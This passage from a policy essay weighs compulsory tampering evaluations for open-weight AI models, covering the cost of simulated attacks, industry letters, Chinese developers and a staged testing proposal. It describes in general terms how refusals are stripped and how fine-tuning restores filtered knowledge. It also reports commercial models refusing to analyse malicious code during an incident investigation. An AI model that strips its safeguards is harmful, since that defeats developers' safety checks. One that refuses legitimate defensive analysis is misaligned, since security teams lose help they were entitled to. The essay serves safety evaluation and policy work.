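The last step is to weigh the information against the burden. Mougan and colleagues give no monetary figures, but the prices assumed earlier allow a rough comparison. A law requiring every developer to spend $1 million on simulated attacks would add about 16% to the cost of a training run like gpt-oss-120b's, but only 0.5% to the cost of a $200 million model. A flat spending requirement would therefore be hard to justify. Mougan and colleagues would consider both the provider's size and whether the provider created its own difficulties. A company that announced a release date before it started testing would have a weak complaint about lack of time.

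In their cybersecurity example, a regulator could start with HonestCyberEval, which shows the model the part of the code that contains a planted flaw. A model that fails with this much help is unlikely to find flaws in real software. If the model succeeds, the regulator could ask for BountyBench, which is more realistic, or CyberGym, which covers more flaws and appears to cost the most.

This reasoning has to change for open-weight models, because an attacker can further train a model that scored low in the first round. A low score should end the evaluation only if further training is unlikely to raise it above the threshold.

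Critics can object that the method leaves a lot to judgement, as Mougan and colleagues acknowledge. A duty that depends on capability also looks circular, since the regulator has to know how capable a model is before deciding whether to test it. The regulator can avoid this circularity by giving a cheap test to a wide range of models and an expensive one only to those that do well on the first.

### Fears of entrenchment, flight and weaker defence

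The opposing case drew wide support in July 2026 through the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), available on Microsoft's website. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies signed it on a Friday, and Google and OpenAI joined that weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The published list now has more than 200 names.

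The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, and keep customers from being locked into one supplier. They accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they think defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" that would stifle competition or drive innovation overseas.

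Hall reports that when Hugging Face investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken in, commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, considers how restricting open-weight models would affect poorer countries. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the chips AI needs, so for most governments downloading a model is one of the few ways to have AI they control. If rich countries restrict access without offering an alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to informal channels and foreign providers, where oversight is weaker. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* goes further and describes the harm restriction would do to innovation and liberty as the greater risk right now.

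None of this is directly about testing. The letter's signatories oppose a ban, but they praise red-teaming and ask for public investment in evaluation frameworks. Gomes lists safety evaluations before release and new tests after modification among the measures that would help. His evidence that restrictions push activity out of sight concerns smuggled chips and employees who use forbidden chatbots, and he gives no case of a developer who moved a release abroad to avoid a test.

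Still, a testing duty could have some of the effects they fear. A large company can spread the cost over many models and keep a permanent team, while a start-up might have to hire one. A slow regulator could delay a release for months without forbidding it. Developers who weren't sure of passing might keep their weights private, and both attackers and defenders would lose access to those models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers.

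Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's position three days after the letter appeared. He opposes a ban and calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He welcomes the full exemption that recent industry proposals would give less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. This exemption would address much of the concern about entrenchment.

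Amodei also disputes the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute. He wants testing to settle such questions, but a tampering evaluation can settle only part of this one, because it measures what an attacker could get from a model and not how fast a country could vaccinate its population.

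Both sides have money at stake, so the reputation of whoever makes an argument is little reason to accept it. Anthropic sells access to closed models, which compete with cheap open ones. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and many other signatories host such models or build products on them.

The two camps are also closer than the dispute over the letter suggested. OpenAI signed the letter, and in September it asked Congress for mandatory national rules based on capability. The rules would include testing protocols, independent assessment and evaluation gates before deployment, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* calls for more American open releases. It proposes that labs receive protection from antitrust law when they cooperate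 on security, and in return publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once those models have passed independent risk evaluations.

Microsoft and Nvidia, which both signed the letter, warn in joint guidance that organisations running open-weight models may have to supply controls that a provider would otherwise handle, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). This is sensible advice for a bank, but it can't replace a duty on the developer, because a criminal who downloads the same model has no reason to follow it.

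### Why not just assume that the safeguards will fail?

Another objection, from people who take tampering seriously, is that if anyone can remove the refusals, the developer could skip the simulated attacks and test a version that never learned to refuse. Cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos told CBS News that the safeguards on an open-weight model are "effectively meaningless". If he is right, there is little point in measuring how long they last.

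This shortcut works well for refusals. The developer doesn't have to search through dozens of attack settings to produce a version that never learned to refuse, and a badly tuned attack can't make the model look safe. The test may even be more conservative than an ordinary tampering test, since it avoids the damage that harmful fine-tuning can do. If this version already crosses the capability threshold, the developer can stop testing and keep the weights private.

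A low score is harder to interpret, because an attacker can also teach the model something new. OpenAI's researchers therefore removed gpt-oss's refusals and also trained it to be "as capable as possible" in biology and cybersecurity. Such training can add a lot of capability, as it did with GLM-5.3.

The shortcut also can't measure the cost of undoing data filtering. In an invented example, two developers filter knowledge of a dangerous subject out of their training data. Each model scores 0.30 on that subject once its refusals are removed, and the threshold is 0.60. An attacker can raise the first model's score to 0.65 with public data and $100 of computing, but doing the same to the second requires data that costs $200,000 to assemble. The shortcut gives both models the same result, although only the second would be reasonably safe to publish. The biological models described earlier resemble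 the first, since many of the missing viral genomes are public.

Unlearning creates a similar problem that is easier to fix. After unlearning, a model may score near chance until one step of fine-tuning restores the knowledge. The developer can avoid underestimating the model by testing a copy saved before unlearning. No such copy exists for a model trained on filtered data, because it never had the knowledge.

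Developers would also have less reason to make refusals hard to remove if they knew the regulator would ignore them. The Combating Terrorism Center describes guardrails as the part of a model for which developers can most fairly be held responsible, because they can test and improve guardrails between releases. Weakening this incentive would do little harm at present, given how easily people remove refusals.

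The shortcut therefore makes a good first stage. It is enough for a model that fails outright, or for one so weak that no plausible amount of training would make it dangerous. A model just below the threshold, or one whose low score depends on filtering, needs further testing.

### How much do real attackers gain?

The benefit of making these evaluations compulsory depends partly on how much harm modified models would do otherwise. The clearest evidence concerns hacking. In October 2026, researchers at CrowdStrike, a security company that signed the open letter, said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). This shows that attackers find open-weight models useful, but not that these attackers had modified the model or that they couldn't have managed with other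 tools.

The evidence on terrorism is mostly about what might happen. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the American think tank CSIS, warns that many claims rest on speculative worst cases, and expects the effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". But the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Stephen Casper co-wrote, points out that leading developers and the British and American AI institutes now treat a major attack as a credible concern. Their concern is a reason to look for evidence, but it doesn't show how much attackers gain from AI.

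Yao Shunyu, the chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent, said in November that the hacking ability of models, and soon their biological ability, "will reach a threshold" where real harm becomes possible. If he is right, past incidents are a poor guide to the size of the problem, and the case for compulsory testing rests mainly on how severe and irreversible the harm could be. That is a reasonable basis for requiring a cheap test, but a weaker one for requiring an expensive test or a long delay.

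### What would a credible test cost?

Nobody has published a full bill for a tampering evaluation. The earlier estimate for a large search of fine-tuning attacks was $480,000 in computing for a model with 405 billion parameters, and $8,300 for one with 6.9 billion. Staff time comes on top. Four specialists working for six weeks at an assumed $100 an hour would cost

4 × 6 × 40 × $100 = $96,000.

The total is then about $576,000 for the large model and $104,000 for the small one. Testing would add only about 0.6% to the cost of a $100 million model. For the small model, staff account for more than 90% of the testing cost. The risk to competition therefore comes less from computing costs than from the need for expertise, which a start-up can't buy in small amounts. A government could reduce this risk by lending out a testing team and sharing tools.

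These totals don't include the cost of hazardous test questions, expert graders and secure machines. Questions and training text for one set of dangerous subjects cost more than $200,000 to produce, but several developers could share them. The totals are also for the full search. Testing a version of the model without refusals would cost much less, and for most models that would be the only test required.

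### Do foreign releases make a national duty futile?

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to stop attackers elsewhere from getting something comparable. According to a Mozilla report that Hall cites, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight in August 2026. If the developers of those models published whatever they liked, an American or European testing requirement would mostly affect the more careful companies.

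Chinese developers have since become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot AI reduced the offensive hacking abilities of their newest models. A draft proposal from China's Ministry of Commerce would ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, and could limit the use of "world-leading" language models abroad. One analyst suggested to Ding and Anderson that the proposal may have as much to do with keeping a strategic asset as with safety.

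These changes weaken the claim that foreign companies will publish regardless, and they give tampering evaluations a new use. Removing material about cyberattacks from a model's training is a form of data filtering. Xiaojian Li, who founded the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, called it a good balance of cost and effectiveness but "not perfect". A tampering evaluation measures whether someone could cheaply train the missing skills back in, but no such results have appeared for the Tencent or Moonshot models.

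A national testing requirement would still have limited effect. Amodei says testing would have to be global to be effective, and would need the Chinese government's agreement. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because it is in China's interest too. Existing models also stay available whatever any country decides.

A national duty to run tampering evaluations would have to take effect before a model is published, because no government can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. A company can still switch off a model that it hosts itself. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department required a licence before Anthropic could give foreigners access to two of its models, and the company switched them off for all its customers. The duty would make little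 difference if an equally dangerous foreign model was already available, but much more if the developer was about to publish the most dangerous open model yet.

### Would a duty produce information or paperwork?

The voluntary system produces little information. Most of the model families in the RAND review met none of the review's criteria, and Özcan and colleagues note that outsiders can't verify whether companies follow their own safety frameworks. Mandatory reporting would at least show whether a developer had tested its model by tampering with it, and how much effort it had put into the test.

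But developers can comply with a testing duty without learning much, for instance by running one weak attack and recording that it failed. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology doubts that regulation will work unless it changes companies' incentives about what to test and how to fix problems, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. The failed replications described earlier support her concern. Even researchers who wanted to find weaknesses missed attacks that later teams found easily, and a company with a launch date has less motivation to look for them.

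Anthropic's draft bill would require companies to test their models, publish the findings and let independent evaluators review the models routinely, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. The government could block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control. Truthout says the labs might pay the evaluators' salaries, which would create a conflict of interest.

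The word "imminent" is a poor fit for open-weight models. Months may pass between a model's release and the day someone finishes modifying it, so the danger might not look imminent while the government could still prevent it. A law meant to cover these models would need to be based on what people could foreseeably do with them after release.

Whether compulsory tampering evaluations produce useful information depends mostly on how the requirement is written. It has to specify how strong the simulated attacker should be, allow someone other than the developer to check the result, and set a consequence for a bad result.

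### What a narrow requirement could contain

The following elements would answer most of the objections above.

1. Scope. The duty applies to a developer who is about to publish the weights of a model with substantial ability in a listed field, such as biology or hacking. It doesn't cover hobbyists who modify models, or models that are already public. Training compute can serve as one signal, but shouldn't be the only trigger.
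2. First stage. The developer tests a version without refusals, with the tools that an attacker would use. A model that scores far below the threshold has finished, unless its score depends on filtered data.
3. Second stage. For the remaining models, the developer trains the version without refusals further in the dangerous field, within a published attacker budget. It repeats each attack and reports the highest score. If it relies on filtering, it also measures how much data and computing would undo it.
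4. Decision rule. The developer records the threshold and the margin before testing. If the result is too high, it can't publish the weights until it has changed the model and tested it again.
5. Independent check. A team that the developer neither chooses nor pays directly repeats the strongest attack and tries some of its own. If it doesn't report within a fixed period, such as 20 business days, the release can go ahead on the developer's own results.
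6. Disclosure. The public gets a short account of the kinds of tampering, the budget and the outcome. Sensitive details go only to the regulator and the checking team.
7. Signed weights. The developer signs the published file cryptographically, as Microsoft and Nvidia recommend, so that users can confirm they have the version that was tested.
8. Help and review. A public institute lends tools and staff to small developers, and updates the list of attacks every year.

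The deadline in the fifth element protects developers from a slow regulator, but an overworked checking team could let a dangerous model through. If a model came close to the threshold in the developer's own tests, it would be better to let the team ask for one extension.

Four existing models show how the stages would have worked if the requirement had been in force.

| Model | First stage | Second stage |
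|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Probably finished, since its harmful answers were less specific than a larger model's | None |
| gpt-oss-120b | Continue, since it beat experts on one biology test without its refusals | Specialised training, which OpenAI did before release |
| GLM-5.3 | Continue, since it matched the best closed model in Z.AI's comparison on one hacking test | Specialised training in hacking; Z.AI has published no result |
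| Evo 2 | Continue, since its developers relied on leaving out viral genomes | Fine-tuning on the missing genomes, which outside researchers did only after release |

A rule written for frontier chatbots would not cover Evo 2, which can't hold a conversation. The requirement's scope should therefore depend on what a model can do in each dangerous field, even if it is unremarkable at everything else.
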